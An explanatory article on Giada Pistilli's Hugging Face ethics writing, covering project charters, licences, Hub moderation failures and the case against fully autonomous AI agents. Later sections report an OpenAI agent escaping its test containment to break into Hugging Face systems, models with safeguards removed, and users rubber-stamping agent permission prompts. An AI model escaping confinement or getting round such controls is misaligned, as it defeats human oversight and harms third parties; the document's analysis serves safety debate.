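# Giada Pistilli's writing for the Hugging Face Ethics and Society newsletter and blog

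## The newsletter, its authors and Pistilli's part in it

The Ethics and Society newsletter is a series of posts on the blog of Hugging Face, a company that runs a public platform for sharing artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its staff started the newsletter in September 2022 and had published seven issues by January 2025. Giada Pistilli, a philosopher who was the company's Principal Ethicist throughout that period, co-wrote several issues and also posted essays on the blog under her own name. Most of this writing is about how people who build and share AI systems can act on ethical values when anyone may download, alter and reuse what they share.

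### Hugging Face and the Hub

Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded Hugging Face in 2016. On its platform, the Hub, researchers, companies and hobbyists post AI models, datasets for training and testing them, and small web demos called Spaces. Most of this material comes from outside the company, so many of Hugging Face's ethical decisions are about what to accept, what to label and when to restrict access as a host. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia said the Hub had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Nvidia agreed that month to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and said it would keep the platform open, as Taha (2026) reported in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*.

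### Pistilli's career

According to her CV, Pistilli came to AI from political science and philosophy. She took a first degree in political science at Teramo in Italy, spent part of 2016 as a trainee with the European Parliament's human rights subcommittee, and then studied ethics and political philosophy at the Sorbonne in Paris, where she wrote her master's dissertation on AI and participatory democracy. From 2019 to 2022 she worked at Les Petits Bots, where she led a team of developers and designers on ethical recommendations for French local governments' chatbots. During that time she also began a doctorate at the Sorbonne on the ethics of conversational AI, supervised by the philosopher Anouk Barberousse. She joined Hugging Face in May 2022 and completed the doctorate in March 2024.

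Pistilli also co-chaired the ethical and legal scholarship group of BigScience, an open research project that Hugging Face hosted in 2021 and 2022. The project built BLOOM, a multilingual language model. According to Polytechnique Insights' biography, *Giada Pistilli*, she coordinated the drafting of an ethical charter, a short statement of the values a project adopts before its work begins. She wrote about the charter repeatedly in later work.

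Pistilli's job at Hugging Face combined research with content policy, the rules on what users may put on the Hub. Her contributor biography at Tech Policy Press, *Giada Pistilli*, also describes her as overseeing the platform's moderation policy. She was therefore writing publicly about rules she helped run. This gave her close knowledge of the hard cases, but it also means her posts cannot replace an outsider's assessment of the company.

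Pistilli has since moved to the science team of Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, where she works on model behaviour and on cultural and multilingual alignment, meaning how well models fit the values and languages of different societies. She moved between November 2025 and the spring of 2026. Her Hugging Face profile page, *Giada Pistilli*, still listed her as Principal Ethicist in early November 2025, and she describes her time at Hugging Face, which began in May 2022, as nearly four years. All the posts discussed here date from before the move.

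### The first issue

Hugging Face published *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022) on 22 September 2022, the autumn equinox. It is signed "Meg, on behalf of the Ethics and Society regulars". Meg is Margaret Mitchell, the company's chief ethics scientist, according to the podcast notes to TWIML AI's *Data Rights, Quantification and Governance for Ethical AI with Margaret Mitchell* (2022). She promised an issue at every equinox and solstice.

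Mitchell began by pointing out that scholars had written about the ethics of AI for decades, but developers had started testing ways to apply ethics in their own work only in the previous ten years or so. Over the same period, machine learning systems had spread into products that affect daily life. Mitchell presented Hugging Face as an experiment in what a technology company looks like when it considers ethics from the start.

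Two decisions in that first issue shaped what followed. The first was to have the work done by the regulars, whom Mitchell described as an open group of people from across the company who meet as equals. Mitchell called it critical that they are "not a dedicated team". The reasoning is that a company makes value-informed decisions throughout its work only if everyone involved accepts some responsibility for the ethical stakes. A separate ethics department can make this harder, because engineers may come to treat ethics as somebody else's job. But when everyone shares a duty, it may be that nobody carries it out, and Mitchell did not say that the regulars could delay or stop a project.

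The second decision was to publish "no global list of values or principles". The regulars would instead share their thinking project by project, because the relevant values depend on a project's context and the effects its makers can foresee. Mitchell added that discussion with the wider community helps identify which values are relevant and whom a system affects. A fixed list gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to, and a company that chooses its values separately for each project has more room to choose convenient ones. General lists do have a known weakness, since a word such as "privacy" gives little guidance until someone applies it to a particular dataset.

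The refusal was also narrower than it sounds. In the same post Mitchell based the approach on three founding principles of the company: collaboration, transparency and responsibility. These are values in the ordinary sense, although they mostly govern how staff should work and don't settle which aim a project should favour when its aims conflict. By June 2023 there was another. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #4* (2023) announced a revised content policy that emphasised consent as a core value of the company. A platform with millions of users probably has to commit to some values, since its moderators need rules that apply to every upload.

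### The regulars and the research team

Hugging Face did have a team dedicated to AI's social effects when Mitchell wrote, a research group called the Machine Learning and Society team, which readers easily confuse with the regulars. In an anniversary post, Hugging Face (2025) dated the team's start to June 2022, three months before the first newsletter, and traced its origin to BigScience. As that project's thousand or more participants moved on, some of the Hugging Face staff among them wanted to keep a place for research on the social, legal and environmental sides of AI, close to the people building the technology. The team counted more than 60 pieces of research over its first three years, including papers, datasets and software tools.

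Yacine Jernite, who had coordinated data work in BigScience, heads the team, according to the biography in the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Yacine Jernite*. Pistilli was a member. In a draft of its web page, Hugging Face's *ML & Society Overview*, the team described itself as a regular contributor to the broader discussions of society and ethics across the company. That wording fits two overlapping groups: a research team with a head and a programme, and a looser group that any employee could join. Hugging Face also ran a public ethics-and-society channel on Discord, where people outside the company could take part.

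Although the group of regulars may have been open to everyone, specialists did a good part of the newsletter's writing, which qualifies Mitchell's point about shared responsibility. Mitchell, Pistilli and Jernite all held posts devoted to ethics or to AI's effects on society, and all three appear repeatedly in the newsletter's credits.

### The issues and their credits

The newsletter kept to its seasonal schedule for the first year at most. Issue 4, on bias in image generators, came out on 26 June 2023, within days of the solstice, when a fourth issue was due. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #6*, on data quality, came out in June 2024, when an eighth was due. The seventh issue, Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), appeared in January 2025, after a tenth was due, though Mitchell still called it a "seasonal newsletter" when announcing it.

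The table below lists the known credits for each issue, including Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, on openness and safeguards. Issues 2 and 5 appear by number only.

| Issue | Date | Subject | Named authors | Pistilli's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 September 2022 | Purpose of the newsletter; approach to values | Margaret Mitchell, for the regulars | No individual credit |
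| 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 2023 | Openness and safeguards on the Hub | Five people sign for the regulars; nine in the citation, led by Irene Solaiman | Signs; second of nine by contribution |
| 4 | 26 June 2023 | Bias in text-to-image models | Elizabeth Allendorf, possibly with others | Unconfirmed |
| 5 | – | – | – | – |
| 6 | 24 June 2024 | Data quality | Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee sign and are the only names in the citation; ten people in the byline | In the byline only |
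| 7 | 13 January 2025 | AI agents | Mitchell, Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni, Pistilli | One of four authors |

Names can appear in a newsletter issue's byline, in the signature at the end, and in the suggested citation. These names often differ, and each place is evidence of something different.

Issue 3 gives the most exact information about contributions, because its citation lists nine names "in descending order of contribution". Pistilli is second, after Solaiman, so she did a large share of the work, although the order does not show which passages she wrote. The signature is a less reliable guide, because Nima Boscarino signs ahead of Pistilli but comes after her in the citation, and four of the nine contributors, including Mitchell, do not sign.

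Pistilli's credit in issue 6 is much weaker. She is ninth of ten people in the byline, and only Ghosh and Kaffee sign the post and appear in its citation. The byline shows that she had some connection with the issue, perhaps as a reviewer or as a contributor to work it describes, but that is not enough to attribute the arguments to her. There is even less evidence of her role in issue 4. Elizabeth Allendorf's Hugging Face profile page lists the issue among Allendorf's articles, which establishes one author but not whether Pistilli contributed.

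On the activity page of *Stable Bias*, a related Hugging Face research project, Mitchell announced issue 7 as work done with Ghosh, Pistilli and Luccioni, and Jernite congratulated the same four colleagues on publishing it. The four thanked three other people at the end of the post, so they evidently distinguished between writing the piece and helping with it. Pistilli shares responsibility for the whole argument, though the credits don't show how much each of the four contributed.

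Issue 7 appears to be the latest. Hugging Face's dated list of the Machine Learning and Society team's work runs to 25 November 2025 and includes issue 7 but no issue 8. This is only moderate evidence, because the list also omits issue 6, which was written by two people who worked on ethics and policy at the company. The list does show what Pistilli worked on after January 2025. Between 4 February and 13 November, ten posts were published under her account, mostly on consent, AI companions and user protection.

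### Three voices on the blog

Those ten posts are in a different category from the newsletter, and this affects how much a reader can infer from the word "we". Posts by the same people reached the Hugging Face blog in three main ways.

Issues signed on behalf of the regulars, such as 1, 3 and 6, are joint statements by a group of employees and carry more institutional weight than an essay by one of them. They contain both arguments and reports of what the company does. In issue 3, Hugging Face staff argued for openness with safeguards and also described the steps the company takes when users flag a model as high risk. Outsiders can check such claims about company practice against the Hub.

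A position taken in a post with several named authors belongs to those authors. Issue 7 is less clear-cut, because it has a newsletter number and its authors call it "this newsletter", but no one signs it on behalf of the regulars. Its recommendation that developers should not build fully autonomous agents (systems that can write and run their own code beyond options the developer has fixed) is best read as the view of its four authors. They mention in the same post that Hugging Face was introducing ways for its users to build and run AI agents, but they don't announce a company ban on fully autonomous agents.

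Pistilli published her 2025 essays as community articles, which are posts that authors publish through their personal accounts. That September she introduced one on her Hugging Face profile page as "my latest piece" for the company, so she regarded the essays as part of her job, but in them she and any co-authors speak only for themselves. A community article does not always express a personal opinion, however. The Machine Learning and Society team's anniversary post also has the heading "Community Article", and in it Hugging Face researchers write as "we" on behalf of the whole team.

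## Project values, documentation and safeguards for open models

Without a global list of values, each project has to write its own. Hugging Face's multimodal learning group, which worked on models that combine kinds of data such as text and images, published an ethical charter on 19 May 2022, four months before the first newsletter, in *Putting ethical principles at the core of the research lifecycle* (2022). The group's researchers and engineers drew up the charter with help from experts in ethics, data governance and privacy. They wrote it at the start of the project, hoping to get outside criticism while they could still change course.

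The charter has five values: be transparent, share open and reproducible work, be fair, be self-critical, and give credit. The group also listed misuses it wanted to prevent, such as harassment, false information meant to cause harm, and careless use in medicine, law, finance or immigration. Some values come with fairly definite duties. Fairness, for example, meant the equal treatment of all human beings, and the group said both the data and the models' outputs should be reviewed for bias.

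The group acknowledged that its values can conflict. For example, sharing a dataset makes research easier to reproduce but may expose people's private information. The group chose to weigh risks and benefits case by case, but the charter does not rank the values or specify who decides when members disagree.

In March 2023 the company published similar guidelines for Diffusers, its code library for diffusion models, which create images by refining random noise in steps. This time the project was already under way. According to Hugging Face's *Ethical guidelines for developing the Diffusers library* (2023), the aim was to guide the library's maintainers when they decide on code that other people contribute. The guidelines list six values: transparency, consistency, simplicity, accessibility, reproducibility and responsibility. The maintainers apply them mainly when a technical choice is ethically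 sensitive, according to the library's documentation, *Diffusers' Ethical Guidelines*.

That documentation also lists the risks the maintainers had in mind, including copyright problems for artists, deepfakes and impersonation without consent. The six values address these risks poorly. Consistency and simplicity are ordinary software virtues, and only responsibility deals directly with harm. Consent is not among the values, although a person shown in a deepfake would object to the lack of it. A maintainer deciding whether to accept a face-copying tool would get more help from the list of risks than from the values.

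Pistilli's name is in the byline of the Diffusers post, but that post and the multimodal charter both use "we" for a whole group. A research paper with Pistilli as first author is better evidence of her own thinking about the method.

### How a charter, a licence and a model card divide the work

*Stronger Together* (2023), by Pistilli, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Jernite and Mitchell, explained why a project needs legal and technical documents as well as a charter. All four worked at Hugging Face, which funded the research.

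Pistilli and her three co-authors argue that charters become vague or ineffective when their writers try to make them universal. Even the Hippocratic Oath differs between countries. Italian doctors promise never to perform acts aimed at causing death, while the American version has no such line. The co-authors follow the philosopher John Dewey, who defined values as "what we care about" and thought people had to work out what is good in each situation. They therefore argue that a team should discuss and negotiate its values before it builds anything. They call drafting a charter a moral exercise because it commits collaborators to norms they helped write.

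A project that chooses its own values risks what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls "ethics shopping", or picking whichever principles are convenient. The proposed remedy is to settle the values early. This probably helps, since a team with no product yet has less to defend, but it helps less when a company's commercial interests predate the project.

A charter also has no legal force, so the paper pairs it with a licence and a model card. The table shows how one value, reproducibility, appears in all three.

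| Document | Question | What it contributes to reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical charter | How ought people to use the technology? | States that reproducibility is one of the project's values |
| Licence | How shall they use it? | Gives users the right to reuse and study the model |
| Model card | How can they use it? | Lists the hardware needed to repeat the training |

A model card also informs the licence, because drafters can use its record of what a model can do and where it fails to decide which harms to cover. BigScience intended its charter to be the central reference for the project's other ethical and legal documents. The charter's commitment to accessibility led BigScience to distribute BLOOM openly, and its commitment to responsibility led to a list of forbidden uses in the licence.

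That licence was a Responsible AI License, or RAIL. Anyone may download and share a model under an open RAIL, but they must attach at least the same restrictions when they share the model or a modified version of it. The licence for BigCode, another open project, also requires people to pass on the model card. Anyone who modifies the model must document their changes in a card at least as good as the original.

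The paper leaves out enforcement because the law varies so much between countries. In France, for example, a copyright holder has to choose between suing for breach of contract and for infringement. Pistilli and colleagues rely more on social norms, pointing out that developers widely respect open-source software licences. But this comparison overstates how well norms would work for RAILs. The popular MIT licence only requires users to include a copyright notice and a permission notice, which takes almost no effort. A RAIL requires some users to give up the use they wanted the model for, and those users are the least likely to be held back by a norm.

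### What the documentation records

A model card describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results. Under the original proposal, developers also had to show whether the model performed about equally well for the different groups of people it might affect.

In Issue 6 of the newsletter, Hugging Face staff applied similar thinking to data, defining good data as data fit for their intended purpose. A model that predicts heart disease needs detailed patient histories and exact medication doses, but it rarely needs patients' phone numbers or addresses. The same records could therefore suit one project and pose a needless privacy risk in another. Nobody can judge a dataset without knowing its purpose, so documentation is part of quality. A dataset card usually records the dataset's purpose, sources and contents, how its makers processed it, and which demographic groups appear in it.

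BigScience had working groups to write these documents, but most people who upload models to the Hub write little or nothing about risks.

### The case against all-or-nothing release

A charter binds the people who agreed to it, but most people who upload models to the Hub have agreed only to Hugging Face's terms. The company therefore needs other ways to deal with their models. Issue 3 of the newsletter, to which Solaiman and Pistilli contributed most, was about this problem.

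In it, Hugging Face staff argued against an "all-or-nothing" view of release, in which a developer either publishes a model for everyone or keeps it closed. They reasoned that a model's effects depend on who uses it, for what, and in what context, and that a single decision to publish or withhold ignores this. Developers and hosts with several levels of control can keep much of the benefit of openness while still discouraging harmful uses. The staff accepted that openness means less control over risk.

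Part of their programme was encouragement. After studying the Spaces that users had contributed, they proposed six tags for ethical work:

- *Rigorous* work follows good practice, for example by checking a model for bias.
- *Consentful* work supports the self-determination of people who use a technology or feel its effects.
- *Socially conscious* work supports social, environmental or scientific efforts.
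- *Sustainable* work looks for ways to make machine learning ecologically sustainable.
- *Inclusive* work widens the range of people who build AI and benefit from it.
- *Inquisitive* work examines inequality and power.

The tags help visitors find good examples but don't limit what anyone else uploads. The staff listed other measures for that. Users can flag any model, dataset, Space or discussion. Visitors must click through a warning to see violent or sexual material tagged "Not For All Audiences". The company also writes model cards for its most-downloaded models and encourages developers to use RAILs.

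The staff said they would look at an artifact's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it when judging it. If users flag a model as high risk, the company considers making it less visible, asking its owner to gate it or make it private, or disabling access.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose someone uploads a small image model that produces pictures of one actress. The uploader trained it on photographs from her social media accounts, gave it a vague name and wrote no model card. A visitor works out what it does and flags it. The flag opens a discussion on the model's page, where the visitor explains the problem. The uploader is supposed to make a reasonable effort to respond, but ignores the discussion.

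Hugging Face staff now look at the three aspects. The model's origin is bad because the actress never agreed to this use of her photographs. The uploader has also handled it badly, adding no model card or audience tag and not replying. When the staff check how the model is used, they find a forum where people share sexual images they have made with it. If the actress had commissioned the same model for a film, with access limited to the studio, all three assessments would be different. Judging by context works well here because nearly identical files can deserve opposite treatment.

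The staff could first remove the model from the trending list and from users' feeds. Fewer people would come across it, but anyone with the link could still download it. Gating would force people to request access, and private status would hide the model from the public, but the company would be asking the uploader to make either change. In a draft of the issue, Hugging Face staff had listed "gating access" as a step of their own, and the published version changed this to a request. A request makes sense for a researcher who has overlooked a risk, but it is little use against someone who built the model to make sexual images of a stranger. In that case the staff would have to disable access, though the newsletter does not say how long they should wait before doing so.

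### The Hub's current rules

The company's formal rules have since become stricter. When it revised its content policy in June 2023, it still preferred to let users and repository owners settle conflicts together, with staff "intervening only when necessary", according to Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, last captured the current policy in October 2026. Its *Hugging Face Content Policy* records that, before uploading content, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The company may remove content, disable access to it, and suspend or close accounts. The policy also bans sexual content made without consent and the publication of other people's private information, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted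 Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), had pressed the company to put such a duty in its terms. It said Australians had downloaded models from hosts such as Hugging Face and used them to create child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children. Hugging Face must now enforce the duty when it learns of breaches or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, as AAP's *Nudifying AI deepfake tools used by students blocked* reported. Issue 3 contained nothing comparable. Its safeguards mostly began after someone complained, and no outside body could penalise the company for being slow.

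The reporting procedure has changed less. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, users who report a repository choose whether the problem is ethical, legal, technical or something else, and the report still opens a public discussion. A public discussion suits a disagreement about biased training data much better than it suits the actress in the example, since it could draw attention to the model she wants removed.

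### What investigators found on the Hub

In *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Gorwa and Veale described licences and access restrictions as important but limited ways for hosts to moderate models. Investigations in 2025 and 2026 showed some of these limits in practice.

Users can only flag what they recognise. In May 2025 Civitai, another site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from payment processors. Civitai users then copied more than 5,000 of these models to the Hub under names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Visitors could not tell from a model's page whom it depicted, but a separate website matched the original names to the copies. Takedowns also achieve little once people have downloaded a model. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real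 people, but its users had software for uploading their copies elsewhere in batches.

404 Media pointed out that the company's policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people, and contrasted their presence with the "consentful" tag. The tag is weak evidence of a broken promise, because the regulars used it to promote good work and never required it for uploads. The company's 2023 policy announcement is stronger evidence, because in it Hugging Face said the policy was meant to address consent in how people's identities are represented. Thousands of disguised models, mostly of famous women, are hard to reconcile with that aim.

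People use models in Spaces through the Hub itself, so copies cannot explain what the European watchdog AI Forensics found there. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), it identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that the Hub ranked as most relevant, then gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and one plain request to show her topless. Seven of the top nine models complied. In a wider review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of checking outputs. None checked users' prompts or images, according to a letter to Delangue from Senator Margaret Wood Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

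The researchers also set up their own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual content, and recorded what people asked for. AI Forensics classed 73% of the requests as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, nearly always a woman, and 6.7% targeted a minor. These figures come only from the researchers' own Spaces, so they don't measure how common such requests are across the Hub. The test of the nine models is harder to dismiss, because the tools were prominent and the researchers used no tricks.

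Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools, but said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan's letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee, asked the company to explain both statements. A week later, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images, and said it had found Spaces on the Hub that could. Testing each Space from time to time is a much smaller job than checking every request, so the prototype does not refute the company's claim, but such testing would probably have caught the tools in the original test. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reported that the European Union was already moving to ban apps that undress people in photographs, and Brandstätter (2026) reported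 that the European Commission was examining the findings.

Language models present a harder problem. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Hub hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. The content policy prohibits models designed to generate malicious code, but a model that no longer refuses requests may have other uses. In October the company took down one such model that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyberattacks. The uploader still offered others, including one whose files users could access only after accepting conditions. Gating offers little protection when the person who removed the safeguards also decides who gets access. Judging by context makes more sense for these models than for tools that undress people in photographs, which have few legitimate uses.

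The regulars had already made their main reply to such criticism in issue 3, where Hugging Face staff argued that openness spreads power, so that many people with different backgrounds can examine AI systems and help prevent harm. The investigations support part of this. Outsiders could test popular Spaces, run their own and trace copied files because so much of the Hub is public. But outsiders who find a harmful model cannot disable access to it themselves. For Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, journalists sent the company a list of web addresses shortly before publication. Hugging Face's head of communications replied that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and invited further reports. She did not respond when the journalists asked whether the company was taking proactive action.

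## The recommendation against fully autonomous AI agents

In January 2025, Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli recommended that nobody develop fully autonomous AI agents. They made the recommendation in *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?*, the seventh issue of Hugging Face's newsletter. They define an agent as a system that takes a goal, breaks it into smaller tasks and carries these out without direct human intervention. Most agents rely on a large language model to choose the next step. The safeguards in issue 3 were for files that one person uploads and another downloads, but agents raise a further problem because they keep acting after their users stop giving instructions.

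### Five levels of agency

In early 2025, companies used the word "agent" for everything from chatbots that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. Pistilli and her co-authors therefore graded systems by how much control the model has over the steps a program takes. They adapted their scale from the launch post for smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents, which had come out about two weeks earlier. The table applies the scale to an invented request to arrange a meeting with three colleagues.

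| Level | Who controls what | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | The developer controls what the system can do and when | The model drafts an invitation. The user checks the calendars and sends it. |
| Router | The developer controls what the system can do; the system controls when | The model recognises a booking, not a cancellation, and starts the developer's fixed booking routine. |
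| Tool call | The developer controls what the system can do and when; the system controls how | The developer's program opens the calendar tool. The model fills in the names, date and length. |
| Multi-step agent | The developer controls the general functions; the system controls which to use, when and how | The model looks up calendars, emails the colleagues, reads their replies, tries another day if someone is busy, and stops when all have accepted. |
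| Fully autonomous agent | The developer defines general functions; the system controls everything it can do and when | One colleague's calendar works with none of the tools. The model writes a program to read it and runs the program. |

A fully autonomous agent can make new tools, while a multi-step agent may surprise its developer only with the tools the developer gave it. If the model writes a program to read a colleague's calendar, that program may be harmless, but the model could also write one that deletes clashing appointments, and the developer would have had no chance to rule that out.

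The scale leaves out the user, even though the paper's main claim is about the control that users give up. It divides control only between the developer and the system, so an agent that asks permission before running any code is on the same level as one that never asks.

### Safety, privacy and trust

Pistilli and her co-authors next took 16 values from research and marketing, including accuracy, efficiency and equity. For most of them, they compared the possible benefits of agents with the risks.

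The safety benefit is that robotic agents could defuse bombs or work in places that are dangerous for people. The main risk is that actions that are safe separately may be harmful in combination. For example, an agent that can read a calendar and send emails could tell a whole office about someone's hospital appointment. Agents that operate a computer's normal screen controls can also delete files or spend money without setting off a warning, because their actions look like the user's own.

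An agent may offer a small privacy benefit by keeping a task confidential from everyone except the agent's provider. But to be useful, it needs details of where its user is going and whom they are meeting. It may also read contact lists and calendars, which contain information about people who never agreed to share it. A breach is worse when one system connects all these sources.

Pistilli and her co-authors knew of no way that AI agents improve trust. They argued that developers have to earn trust by showing that a system is safe and reliable. They also warned that people are more likely to trust a system when they shouldn't if it is usually right. For example, someone whose agent has booked fifty meetings correctly will probably not check the next one.

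This method is good at showing that a benefit and a harm can have the same cause. Access to the calendar makes the agent useful and also lets it leak the appointment. But the method doesn't estimate how often the harms occur or provide a rule for weighing one value against another.

### From the values to the recommendation

The recommendation follows from three premises:

1. The more control people give up to a system, the more risks arise from it.
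2. A system that can write and run code beyond the options its developer controls is able to override all human control.
3. Safety failures open the way to other harms, such as breaches of privacy and security, and misplaced trust makes these worse.

Pistilli and her co-authors concluded that developers should not build fully autonomous AI agents. They thought semi-autonomous agents might be worth their risks, depending on how autonomous they are, what tasks they can do and how people control them.

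The argument also needs a premise about benefits, because a risky technology can be worth building if its benefits are large enough. A month later, the same four authors supplied that premise in a research paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), where they wrote that they found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. Yet the paper's appendix lists benefits for fully autonomous agents, including the complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on climate problems. Mitchell and her colleagues may have meant that semi-autonomous agents could deliver most of the same benefits, which is a reasonable view, but they did not argue for it in detail.

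The authors also rated 14 values by how they change from one level of autonomy to the next. They judged that risks to safety, privacy and security grow with autonomy. For assistiveness, efficiency and relevance, they thought benefits and risks could both grow. Some people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the hope that it will help with problems such as hunger and climate change. The authors replied that if anyone develops AGI, humans should always keep some control over it. This reply restates their position without showing that AGI under human control would bring the same benefits.

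"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" uses a false alarm in 1980 as its main historical example. American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching, and bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The case is good evidence for keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions. It is little help in deciding where to draw the line between levels of agent, because the computers that raised the alarm were not writing their own code.

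In March 2025, Pistilli and her three co-authors made their case to general readers in an *MIT Technology Review* article, *Why handing over total control to AI agents would be a huge mistake*. They proposed open-source agents as part of the answer, because outsiders can check how much control people really have, and gave smolagents as an example.

### Whether risk rises with autonomy

The first premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is qualitative. For the February paper, the authors collected statements about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, sorted them by value, and judged how increasing autonomy affects each value. They did not count incidents or compare the harm done by agents run at different levels of autonomy. Some of the ratings are also inconsistent. In the main text, the authors rate the risks of humanlike design as increasing with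 autonomy, but in the appendix they write that these risks may or may not increase.

Autonomy is also only one source of risk. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent's tools limit its agency, while its autonomy is the extent to which its designers meant it to work without the user. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision and do almost no harm. Another agent may consult its user often but have access to files, a web browser and a bank account, so one bad approval can do serious harm. Agency and autonomy tend to rise together on the newsletter's scale, which makes it hard to tell which of them causes the risk.

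An agent that moved from level 2 to level 3 on a rival scale by Mirsky, which runs from 0 to 5, would probably become less dangerous. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task by itself, while a level 3 agent can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses this scale and places its own agents at about level 2, although they send emails, manage files and run commands on a computer.

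### Running code and escaping control

The second premise depends on what counts as full autonomy, which issue 7 defines in two ways. In the text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond constrained code options controlled by the developer". The table of levels requires only that the model write and run new code. Many agents meet only the table's definition, because their code runs inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, programs and networks it can reach.

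Smolagents is one of the clearest cases because its main type of agent acts by writing Python code, which puts it at the top of the newsletter's scale. By default, however, the code can load only modules the developer has allowed, and developers can run it in a sandbox. By the table's standard, Hugging Face was distributing a tool for building the agents that four of its staff said nobody should develop. By the text's standard, smolagents builds semi-autonomous agents, so there is no conflict.

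Pistilli and her co-authors evidently had the second reading in mind. They thanked Aymeric Roucher, who co-wrote the smolagents launch post, for contributing to both the newsletter and the paper, and they praised the library for its sandboxes in their *MIT Technology Review* article. But smolagents is open source, so anyone can loosen its limits, just as people remove safeguards from open language models. The recommendation is for developers to keep the constraints in place, but the library cannot force them to.

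Later writers still define full autonomy differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which would be plainly wrong under the definition in the newsletter's table. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) says that recent position papers oppose full autonomy in another sense, that of a system that can set or change its own objectives. It also gives a reason to want such systems, since an agent that could adjust its objectives might resolve choices in which its goals conflict. The paper leaves open whether that would be worth the risk, and suggests that people may want to reserve some of these choices for themselves. Another position paper, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), sides with the four authors in its title.

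Feng and colleagues offer the most useful alternative, because they treat autonomy as something a developer chooses. They cite the four authors' paper among the concerns about agents, but they grade an agent by the role left to its user:

- An *operator* directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent.
- A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
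- An *approver* is asked only about risky or blocked steps.
- An *observer* can watch but not steer.

To show that the level of autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent, with the same model and tools, at all five levels. Those tools include running code, so the newsletter's table would call the agent fully autonomous every time. The user-based scale is better for deciding how much people should supervise an agent, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to sort companies' agents by risk. The scale is less informative about what a system could do if its limits failed, which was the four authors' main worry.

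That worry grew stronger in July 2026, when an agent OpenAI was running in a security test escaped its confinement and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. The break-in supports the second premise, since the agent got past limits that its developers had set and trusted. It does not show that such an agent can override all human control, because Hugging Face's staff detected and removed it, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Nor does the incident support or undermine the first premise, because a single case cannot show how risk changes with the level of autonomy.

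The incident also counts against defining full autonomy by whether an agent can choose its own objectives. Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that the system had not gone rogue "in the sci-fi sense" and had treated the internet as one more obstacle to its goal. A ban on agents that set their own objectives might not have covered this system. The newsletter's definition, which is about code and constraints, fits it better.

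People can accept the second premise and still prefer a different remedy. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* drew older lessons from the break-in, such as isolating whatever runs code and giving each system as few privileges as possible. The four authors could reply that OpenAI's test environment was meant to be isolated too. None of them appears to have commented publicly on what the incident means for their recommendation.

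The break-in also fits the third premise, because a containment failure at one company became a security breach at another. But that premise applies to all capable agents. The paper's example of a security failure is an agent with email access that someone exploits to obtain confidential data, and such an agent need not write any code. The premise is a reason for caution about agents in general, but it does little to justify a ban that begins at the fifth level.

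### When approval becomes a formality

The authors prefer semi-autonomous agents because people keep some control over them, so their case depends on how well people use that control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has some of the best evidence on this. Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, used to ask for permission before many of its actions, and users approved 97% of these requests.

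Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

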